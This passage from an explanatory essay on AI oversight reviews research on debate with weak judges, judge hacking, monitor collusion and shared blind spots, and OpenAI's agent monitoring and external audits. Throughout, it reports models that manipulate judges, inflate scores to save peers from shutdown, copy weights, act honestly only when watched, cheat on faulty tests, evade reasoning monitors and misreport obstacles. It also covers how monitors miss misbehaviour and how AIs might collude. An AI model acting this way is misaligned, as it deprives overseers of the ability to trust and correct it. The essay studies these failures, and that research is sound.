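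In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9 percent probability of being true. About one of them is then probably false, which is enough to defeat an argument that needs them all. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any single estimate is wrong. The dishonest debater, rather than the honest one, now has to find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average while using about as much computing power as its opponent. However, their method also rejects some correct arguments, because it requires an argument to be stable. This roughly means that slightly lowering the probability of each smaller claim must not overturn the conclusion. A long proof that fails if any one of its steps fails would not qualify. The requirement is cautious and seems reasonable for arguments built from uncertain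 human judgments, but a correct alignment argument might well be unstable.

The first version of the paper's main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake, and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026. Mathematicians can correct each other this way because they agree on what a valid proof is. They would find it harder to settle whether stability is the right requirement for a safety argument.

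### Experiments on debate with weak judges

Early experiments left it unclear whether debate helps in practice. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that it helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. They compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not the consultants were right. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but not consistently more accurate than when they answered alone. Part of the earlier benefit had probably come from debaters quoting useful passages from the hidden text.

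Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can already see everything. A stronger model solved a problem, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They tested five pairs of models on programming contests or on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The judges' score was the average of their accuracy on right answers and their accuracy on wrong ones. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by about 14 to 16 points for three pairs, though one of those gains shrank to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Debate made no measurable difference for the other two pairs.

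Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge. Those judges also verified answers themselves less often when a critic was present. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, did so in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts under consultancy, without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. The study tested only five pairs of models, so this pattern may not hold in general.

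A judge could benefit from debate without being good at the task. Gemini 3 Flash did, although it could solve only 12.5 percent of the logic puzzles, against 62.5 percent for the model it judged. This supports Leike's view that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A wrong answer to one of these puzzles usually conflicts with something in the puzzle, and the judge can check for the conflict once a critic points it out. A single critique helped as much as a debate with further rounds.

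However, the judges who benefited ended up almost exactly as accurate as the critic, so debate gave them nothing beyond the critic's own ability. These critics had no reason to mislead anyone, but an overseer who relies on a critic this way needs grounds for trusting it that the debate alone can't provide.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges who already had opinions. They used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and arranged each condition so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. In all, 507 people took part. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy gave no improvement. Debate corrected a lot of false beliefs but did not make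 people reliable judges. Their final accuracy was not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and with roughly 90 people in this condition, that difference could be due to chance.

The paper's title overgeneralizes about AI judges. When the researchers gave the models no starting beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that might be chance. These models mostly knew the answers already, so the result is weak evidence about judging work beyond one's ability. The small open models were closer to that situation, and debate didn't significantly help any of them. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

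Using more judges helped when the judges were people, but not when they were AI systems. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI panels, and larger panels did no better than smaller ones. Letting the AI judges talk to each other helped only panels of seven that mixed different models.

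### What training does to a weak judge

A judge that does well in a single experiment may do badly when used to train a model, because the model gets thousands of chances to learn what the judge will accept. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when an AI judge approved their solutions without seeing the correct answers. In the worst case, the share of a model's answers that the judge approved rose from 62 percent to nearly all, while the model's accuracy fell from 33 percent to 2 percent. Even a much better judge accepted a neatly written solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

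Wang examined whether the judge's own skill or the capability gap between judge and model determines how many wrong answers the judge accepts. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start accepted fewer wrong answers, while the size of the gap had no clear effect. If that holds more widely, developers might gain more from improving their overseers than from keeping successive models close in capability. But Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with only 12 combinations of model and judge. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, so the experiments provide little evidence about a judge that is less capable than the model it judges.

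Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a judge that fell behind the model it was judging. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge.

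Without debate, the model learned to manipulate the judge. It declared problems flawed and used an authoritative tone. It also wrote comments as if it were the judge, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers included them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the model's accuracy peaked and then declined.

With debate, a second copy of the model tried to convince the judge that each solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without debate and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with this judge without debate and training on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak, so a developer without the correct answers wouldn't have to guess when to stop training.

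The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited their length. They think debate training will lead to this kind of manipulation unless developers restrict the debaters. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the other model of misreading the question. Letting the other model reply offset most of the damage. The researchers also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was on, but it improved only slowly. The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions well enough, but the judge was hard to persuade.

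Kenton and colleagues regard their results as good news for debate. The results are the best evidence so far that debate can protect a weak judge during training, but they come from mathematics problems with definite answers and a judge only about ten points behind the model it judged. The researchers don't know whether the benefit would carry over to fuzzy tasks, where a persuasive wrong argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one.

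### Overseers who are inclined to agree

Human overseers have their own weaknesses. Recchia and colleagues studied overseers who knew that an AI system was right most of the time but not always, as real overseers usually would. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75 percent of them right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate on questions that the model got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong.

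Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had done better than either the people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. The teams may have succeeded mainly because people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted whatever the model said, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

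Simply trusting the model is a hard strategy to beat. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability $a$. An overseer overturns a share $d$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones. The overseer does better than someone who accepts everything only if

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If a model is right 75 percent of the time, an overseer can improve on its accuracy only by being more than three times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If the model is right 99 percent of the time, the overseer must be more than 99 times as likely. Deferring to the model therefore makes more sense on average as models improve, even if the few remaining errors are the ones that matter most.

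Rhetoric can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right, though the study was too small to show an effect for any single trick. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric probably has less effect, although training a debater would also reinforce whatever tricks worked.

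### Which links in the chain people can check

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes keeping persuasion out of the decision. A person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is 10 percent and the checks are independent, a false claim passes three of them one time in a thousand. The rule is attractive for tasks that have such checks, and many tasks in a chain of successors do. A weaker overseer can run tests on the code that trains the next model, repeat an experiment, check a formal proof, or confirm that a new method raises a score that people already trust. Anthropic's automated researchers succeeded on tasks of this last kind.

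An overseer can also confirm a reported problem fairly easily. If a critic claims that a model lies in a certain situation, the overseer can put the model in that situation and check whether it lies. Critics seem most useful for finding problems, since in experiments by Elasky and colleagues their main effect was usually to help judges recognise wrong answers.

Confirming that a model is honest is much harder than catching it in a lie, because no single observation shows that it will never lie. Somebody has to decide which situations to test, whether the tests measure the right thing and how much the results have in common. Passing a check for one kind of danger may not rule out others. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. So even if overseers could check nearly all the daily work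 in a chain of successor models, someone would still have to decide, each time a new model takes over, whether the evidence is good enough to trust it.

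## Whether AI overseers collude or share their errors

A monitor that reports nothing suspicious may be right, but it may also be colluding with the model it watches, or it may share the model's blind spots and so make correlated errors. It may also have noticed that the model broke a rule but did not report it because other AI systems had let similar violations pass.

A monitor's report reads the same whether the monitor is colluding, has picked up a habit of going along with other systems, or has a blind spot. Its written reasoning may offer some clues. The habit may appear openly there, since the monitor isn't trying to hide it. A monitor with a blind spot will sincerely explain why a flawed step is correct. A colluding monitor might write the same explanation without believing it, and a reader who doesn't understand the work can't tell the difference.

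Changing the monitor's situation should reveal more. The table gives the result to expect if only one of the failures is present.

| What people change | The monitor is colluding | The monitor goes along with others | The monitor shares the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| They plant the same flaw in an unrelated system's work | It reports the flaw | It reports the flaw, unless it has seen others approve it | It misses the flaw again |
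| They hide what other systems approved | Little changes | It reports more | Nothing changes |
| They use another developer's monitor | The new monitor reports more, unless it joins in | Little changes if the new monitor has the same habit | The new monitor reports more if its blind spots differ |

A colluding monitor that recognises these tests could imitate one of the other patterns, so the tests are best at identifying failures that don't involve scheming.

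### Whether a weak and a strong AI could strike a deal

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can make collusion a losing strategy even for a self-interested superintelligence. He sets out the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of a technical report he wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His solution is to use many AI systems with different training and opposing roles, so that some propose answers and others look for faults in them. Any one of the critics can expose a plot. Each system gets only the information its task requires and can communicate only through a few narrow channels. It also starts every question afresh, so it can't build up trust with a partner or punish one that talked. (In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does something similar when it locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share.)

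Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to use several independent critics, since they catch more mistakes than one. This benefit depends on the critics being independent. If each of ten monitors has an independent 20 percent chance of reporting a plot, the plot goes unreported about 11 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if the ten are copies that always make the same choice.

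In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that using AIs to check one another stops working once they are intelligent enough. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs a piece of nanotechnology, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks it. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, so it doesn't need to know what the checker wants. The two don't have to exchange messages either, because each can reason about how the other's code would behave. Their goals differ, but both would rather have half the universe than be caught and get nothing.

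Yudkowsky says the bargain works only if the checker can verify the designer's commitment, which "excludes human-level intelligences". He also describes a version without a commitment, in which the designer hides inside its design a new superintelligence built to divide the universe between the designer and the checker. That version also needs a superhuman checker, because nobody else could see what the hidden system would do.

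Drexler and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about whether people can stop AI systems from learning enough about one another to rely on a deal. Drexler thinks that varied training and restricted information would make it too risky for a system to rely on a partner. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to get past these restrictions by reasoning. They also picture different kinds of systems. Drexler's answer questions and may have no long-term goals, whereas both of Yudkowsky's have the goal of reshaping the universe.

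Drexler has less to prove than Yudkowsky because he needs only one practical arrangement that prevents collusion. The failure of a different arrangement doesn't refute him. Yudkowsky's claim covers any group of sufficiently intelligent agents, although he says only that they could "probably" act as one. Nobody can test either claim directly until such agents exist.

A weak model overseeing a strong one falls between these two cases. The two models can't make Yudkowsky's bargain as long as the monitor can't verify what the strong model intends. A monitor that can't tell a sincere promise from a false one will respond to both the same way, so the strong model has no reason to make a sincere one, and the monitor should expect nothing in return for its silence. The strong model would do better to fool the monitor, which it can do without the monitor's cooperation.

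But the pair also lacks most of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion difficult. There are only two systems, one company has usually built both from much the same data, and they may deal with each other thousands of times. They also need no bargain if they already share goals, as in *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 and Agent-5 collude because Agent-4 built its successor to be loyal. And the monitor's inability to verify a promise protects only the early stages of a chain of overseers, because a later overseer could be capable enough to verify one while still being weaker than the model it oversees.

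### Models that protect their colleagues

Today's models sometimes protect another AI system without any agreement between them. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) replicates an earlier study. In its experiments, a model had to score another agent's work, where a low score would lead to that agent's shutdown, or manage server files that included the agent's weights. The model also had access to a record of how well the two had worked together, summarized as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The researchers checked whether the model inflated scores, tampered with the shutdown mechanism, copied the weights to another server, or behaved honestly only when it believed people were watching.

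Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, biased their evaluations in the other agent's favour, and did so more when they had a good history with it. The replication confirmed the direction of the original result but not its size. Its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different figures when they reran that model.

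The most informative test replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the person about as much as an AI. So the behaviour doesn't seem to be solidarity among machines, and may be closer to a reluctance to get a colleague fired. That reluctance still makes a model a bad monitor, but people can reduce the problem by not telling it who did the work or what will happen after a low score.

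The models' reasoning often showed what they were doing. Another model classified the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, and in 99 percent of them it labeled the reasoning as mentioning a conflict with the instructions and giving a justification, so someone who read that reasoning could have caught the misbehavior.

The replication is less encouraging about using small models as trusted overseers. Among Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the smaller ones tended to protect their peers more, although the pattern was uneven. Some of this may be confusion rather than loyalty, since the smallest model looked up its history with the other agent only about 46 percent of the time until the researchers added a reminder.

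Training may also change how a model protects its peers without reducing how often it does so. The researchers tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, at three stages of its training. The combined rate of misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percent. A developer who tracked only how often the model copied the weights would have seen the rate fall from 9.1 to 2.8 percent and thought the training was working, but the rate of behaving honestly only when watched rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percent.

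### Whether AI judges favour their own kind

A judge might also give higher marks to answers from its own model or its own developer's models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), based on 13,760 judgments of medical answers, all eight AI judges did this, ranking their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. But telling the judges which model had written each answer made the bias slightly smaller, which isn't what we would expect if the bias came from loyalty. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) reports a similar bias in how four AI judges scored the handling of customer complaints, though GPT-5's was much weaker than the others'.

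Much of the apparent favouritism may be poor judgment. A model that gets a question wrong often can't recognise why its answer is wrong, so it may prefer that answer regardless of who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies with a control for this. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge preferred it as often. On average, poor judgment of this kind accounted for 89.6 percent of the favouritism measured by the earlier methods, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

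On a reading test, for example, Qwen2.5-7B seemed to prefer its own wrong answers 30 percent of the time. With the control, it preferred them 6.5 percentage points less often than other models' wrong answers. Some bias remained on a set of open-ended requests, where Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points.

There is better evidence that models share preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by AI systems. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges. Across products, research papers and films, any extra preference for a model's own writing was only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment would probably have missed a real effect smaller than about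 3 or 4 points.

The study closest to the work of an alignment overseer found that AI judges showed almost no favouritism towards their own company's models. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), models from three companies graded about 450 transcripts for signs of misaligned behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models on a five-point scale, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. After an adjustment for how each judge used the scale, the bias was 0.01 points. The most likely explanation is that the Claude models behaved better, and human graders also supported the AI judges' verdicts. However, the agreement between the three judges is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

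### How alike the mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate how much more often the models agree than chance would predict:

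$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, calculated from the probabilities each gives to every possible answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. If two models each get 90 percent of ten-option questions right, chance agreement is about 81 percent. If they agree 90 percent of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.47. Independent models score 0, and identical, fully confident ones score 1.

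Even moderate similarity can do a lot of damage to oversight. Consider a monitor that checks a model's answers by working out its own, where each is wrong with probability $a$. In the simpler measure on which Goel and colleagues build, which records only whether each model is right, a similarity of $k$ means that both are wrong on the same question with probability

$$a^2 + k\,a(1-a)$$

If a model and its monitor are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 percent of the time. At a similarity of 0.5, both are wrong 5.5 percent of the time. The monitor is as accurate as before, but it can miss more than five times as many of the model's errors.

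Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model scored 41. A judge with the same mistaken beliefs as the model it marks will accept that model's wrong answers without colluding.

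In a repeat of the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more from weak teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. On average, the teachers scored 79.2 percent, their students 82.5 percent, and copies of the students trained on the correct answers 86.3 percent, which gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.46.

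But the students could in principle score above the supposed ceiling, because the teachers correctly answered some questions that even those copies got wrong. The students got 42 percent of these questions right. Combining all the knowledge available to teacher and student would have given a score of 89.2 percent, and the PGR is only 0.33 when measured against that figure. A weak teacher whose knowledge differs from the student's may therefore be more useful than a more similar one with a better score.

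Overseers that make different mistakes from the models they check may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and differences in question difficulty don't seem to explain this. Using another company's model as the overseer might therefore help less than people hope. Models in one company's chain are probably even more alike, since each helps to train the next.

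Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and mostly small open models, so it isn't clear how far their results apply to the most capable systems or to a monitor that reads code. They also found only a correlation between similarity and generous marking. Showing that similarity causes the generous marking would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

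### How one accepted cheat spreads

An agent can also learn from other agents which rules it can get away with breaking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them sessions of a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Every agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The agents were told not to write code that merely fitted the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task.

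When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted it, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Other models differed a lot. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one.

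The cheating doesn't look like collusion. In one experiment, when the cheater posted a message recommending its method, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the cheat was permissible because it had been accepted earlier. Some agents cheated without seeing anyone else do it. Of the agents who worked alone and read that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and hadn't read this.

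The agents also learned how to cheat from the record, which makes catching them less effective. In one experiment, the AI reviewer that decided which programs to accept was another session of the same model as the workers. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so on this simple task it neither covered for its copies nor shared their blind spots. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, although the record showed that the reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats.

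Vaid didn't give a reviewer a record of other reviewers approving cheats. Doing so would test more directly whether overseers pick up the same habit. If they do, one careless approval could weaken every later check that uses the same record.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. After an agent warned its team that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade the cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether the system had accepted the earlier cheat, compared with 82 percent when the record said it had. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

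Cheating could spread through larger groups too. Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where agents could see the work of six neighbours but not whether the system had accepted it. Over three rounds, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest 2 percent. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12 percent.

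The habit of cheating didn't last long. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on their second problem.

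### Collusion between generations

The collusion in *AI 2027* requires two generations of AI to share a long-term aim, keep it through further training, and act on it while hiding it from people. None of these studies shows models doing that. The models that protected their peers did so within a single task, after reading a history researchers had written for them. Vaid's agents copied one another but had no common aim, and a handover removed most of the effect.

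An aim might be more likely to survive if it passed through training, because an older model can write the examples a newer one learns from, or grade the newer one's answers. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats that end up in training data would cause lasting misalignment. Work by Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggests that screening the data might not prevent this, since harmful examples can pass the screening. But a model that could pass on its goals this way might not try to, and its successor might not protect it.

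Researchers could test for collusion with a harmless aim, like the catchphrase Leike proposed for deliberately misaligned models. They would train a model to pursue the aim secretly, let it prepare training data for a stronger model, and then ask each to monitor the other. The two models would be colluding if each reported the aim in unrelated models but not in its partner. Finding no collusion would be only mildly reassuring, because the bargain Yudkowsky describes depends on abilities that today's models may not have.

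## What AI companies' own use of AI overseers has shown

Some evidence about oversight comes from the everyday work of AI companies, which already use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. In March 2026 OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring the coding agents its staff use. The monitor had reviewed tens of millions of the agents' sessions, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 sessions set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

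The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, and older models also checked the same sessions. OpenAI accepted the risk that a monitor so similar to the agents might share any bad goals an agent had. It did so partly because most of the misbehaviour it had seen came from agents trying too hard to finish a task, which a monitor has no obvious reason to hide.

### A weaker model watches a stronger one

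OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a larger system with four layers. Probes scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If something looks wrong, an investigating agent goes through the whole history and can run code to test what happened. For sensitive work, the investigation also compares the transcript with network logs and other records that don't depend on what the agent wrote.

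OpenAI's monitor now seems to be weaker than some of the models it reviews. OpenAI tested monitors built on three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Diario TI reports that Sol caught significantly more cases than the other two, although OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. If Sol is also the monitor in daily use, as the tuning suggests, a model from July 2026 is monitoring GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. OpenAI gives no numerical detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how many more cases a stronger monitor would catch.

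OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all internal use of its Codex coding agent and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, internal Codex sessions and the most advanced training runs go straight to an AI reviewer. For other work, the reviewer reads anything that probes flag, plus a random 5 percent of the rest.

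The random sample guards against kinds of misbehaviour that the probes don't recognise, but only if the misbehaviour happens often. If the probes always miss a certain kind of act, each instance has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the reviewer, so a single serious act would probably go unseen. That kind of act would have to happen 14 times before the reviewer was more likely than not to have seen it.

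### How much a quiet monitor proves

In March, OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported on their own, and some that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but employees report what they notice, and those cases may also be easy for a monitor to catch.

The number of sessions a monitor reads also proves less than it seems to. Suppose that $M$ serious cases occur and that the monitor catches each one with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that it raises no alarm at all is $(1-q)^M$, which falls below 5 percent only if

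$$M > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

If the monitor catches half of such cases, a report of none is good evidence that there were fewer than five, but if it catches one in a hundred, there could have been almost 300. The tens of millions of harmless sessions don't appear in the formula because the limit depends on $q$, the share of serious cases the monitor recognises. Against a scheming model that knows what the monitor misses, $q$ could be close to zero, and a report of none would then rule out almost nothing.

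OpenAI accepts that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures can take a long time to show up in ordinary work. It therefore gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for situations where a model misbehaves. The auditors can change the task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI wants this auditing to become a core part of its case that a model is safe.

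An auditor that finds no problems may have missed some, and so may a monitor that raises no alarms. Still, a long and inventive search that finds nothing is better evidence that there are no problems than a short one.

### Whether a weaker model can read a stronger one's reasoning

OpenAI studied weaker monitors before it began to depend on them. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the company's aim of having trusted but weaker monitors oversee stronger agents that may not be trustworthy. The researchers built 13 evaluations to measure how well a monitor can predict what an agent has done, and tested monitors of different ability on the same model, GPT-5 Thinking.

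Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors also improved when they had more time to reason, especially if they could see the chain of thought. A weaker monitor can therefore make up some of the difference by using more computing power, provided the stronger model's chain of thought is informative. The results varied by subject. In one test of whether a model was telling people what they wanted to hear, its reasoning revealed very little.

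The researchers also found a way to make the overseer's job easier without improving the overseer. A smaller model that reasons for longer can reach a similar level of ability to a large one and be easier to monitor, because the large model can do more of its thinking in internal computations that a monitor can't read. The smaller model needs more computing power to do this, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain accepts a much larger tax when it replaces Agent-4 with a model that has to think in English. The researchers trained each of their models only once, so some of the measured differences may be due to chance.

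At the end of 2025, the outlook for monitoring models' reasoning was fairly good, since reinforcement learning had not made it noticeably harder in two of OpenAI's largest training runs. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) committed OpenAI to publishing such measurements with each new reasoning model for as long as it relies on them.

Guan and colleagues also corrected a misleading evaluation result, which had suggested that sandbagging became harder to detect as training went on. The researchers had compared 30 answers to a problem under normal conditions with 30 given after a change meant to induce sandbagging. Even when the change has no effect, the second set will contain more wrong answers about half the time by chance. Many of the supposed cases of sandbagging late in training were this kind of noise, so there was no sandbagging in them for the monitor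 to detect. A stricter filter left too few real cases for any measurement. Companies will meet this problem more often if alignment improves, because a model that rarely misbehaves gives them few chances to test its monitor.

By November 2026 the results were worse. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the safety report published with the model), it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), expects chain-of-thought monitoring to lose most of its value in the cases that matter, and sees no plan at OpenAI to prevent this. He accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the reasoning and the actions. A model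 that can evade a monitor may not do so in ordinary work, but the argument for weaker monitors rested largely on stronger models being easy to read.

OpenAI tries not to teach its models to hide their reasoning. NDTV Profit reports that when a training example sets off a monitor, the company keeps the example and leaves its reward unchanged, because it has seen models that lost reward for revealing a cheat keep cheating and stop mentioning it. As a result, a successful cheat is still rewarded even when the monitor recognises it. Models probably still face some pressure to hide their reasoning, because OpenAI uses the number of alerts to help decide whether to continue, change or stop a training run. Choosing between runs this way favours models that set off fewer alerts, including any that are merely better at avoiding them.

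### What outsiders could check

Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found gaps in the coverage of the system OpenAI was using in July and estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Using a more capable monitor would not help with the traffic that isn't monitored.

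OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review. It has since extended monitoring to all its most advanced training runs and evaluations, and is moving towards checking long-running agents at least every 30 minutes. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses. METR at first repeated an assurance that OpenAI had fixed them all, then corrected its statement on 29 October because one fix was still under way, Diario TI reports.

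That correction shows how much outside assessors still depend on the company they are assessing. Rein works at METR and Kaufman at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They had access to OpenAI's code and documents and interviewed about a dozen of its staff, but they worked with an escort, on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently reveal what it had removed. They also had not verified the fixes.

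Rein had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems earlier in the year. METR (2026) reported in March that he found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. None of them severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

Both companies have since given outsiders a more lasting role. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees' and could publish their findings, subject to narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements should make it harder for a company to publish only the reassuring results, but the company still decides how much its assessors may examine.

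### What people did with the warnings

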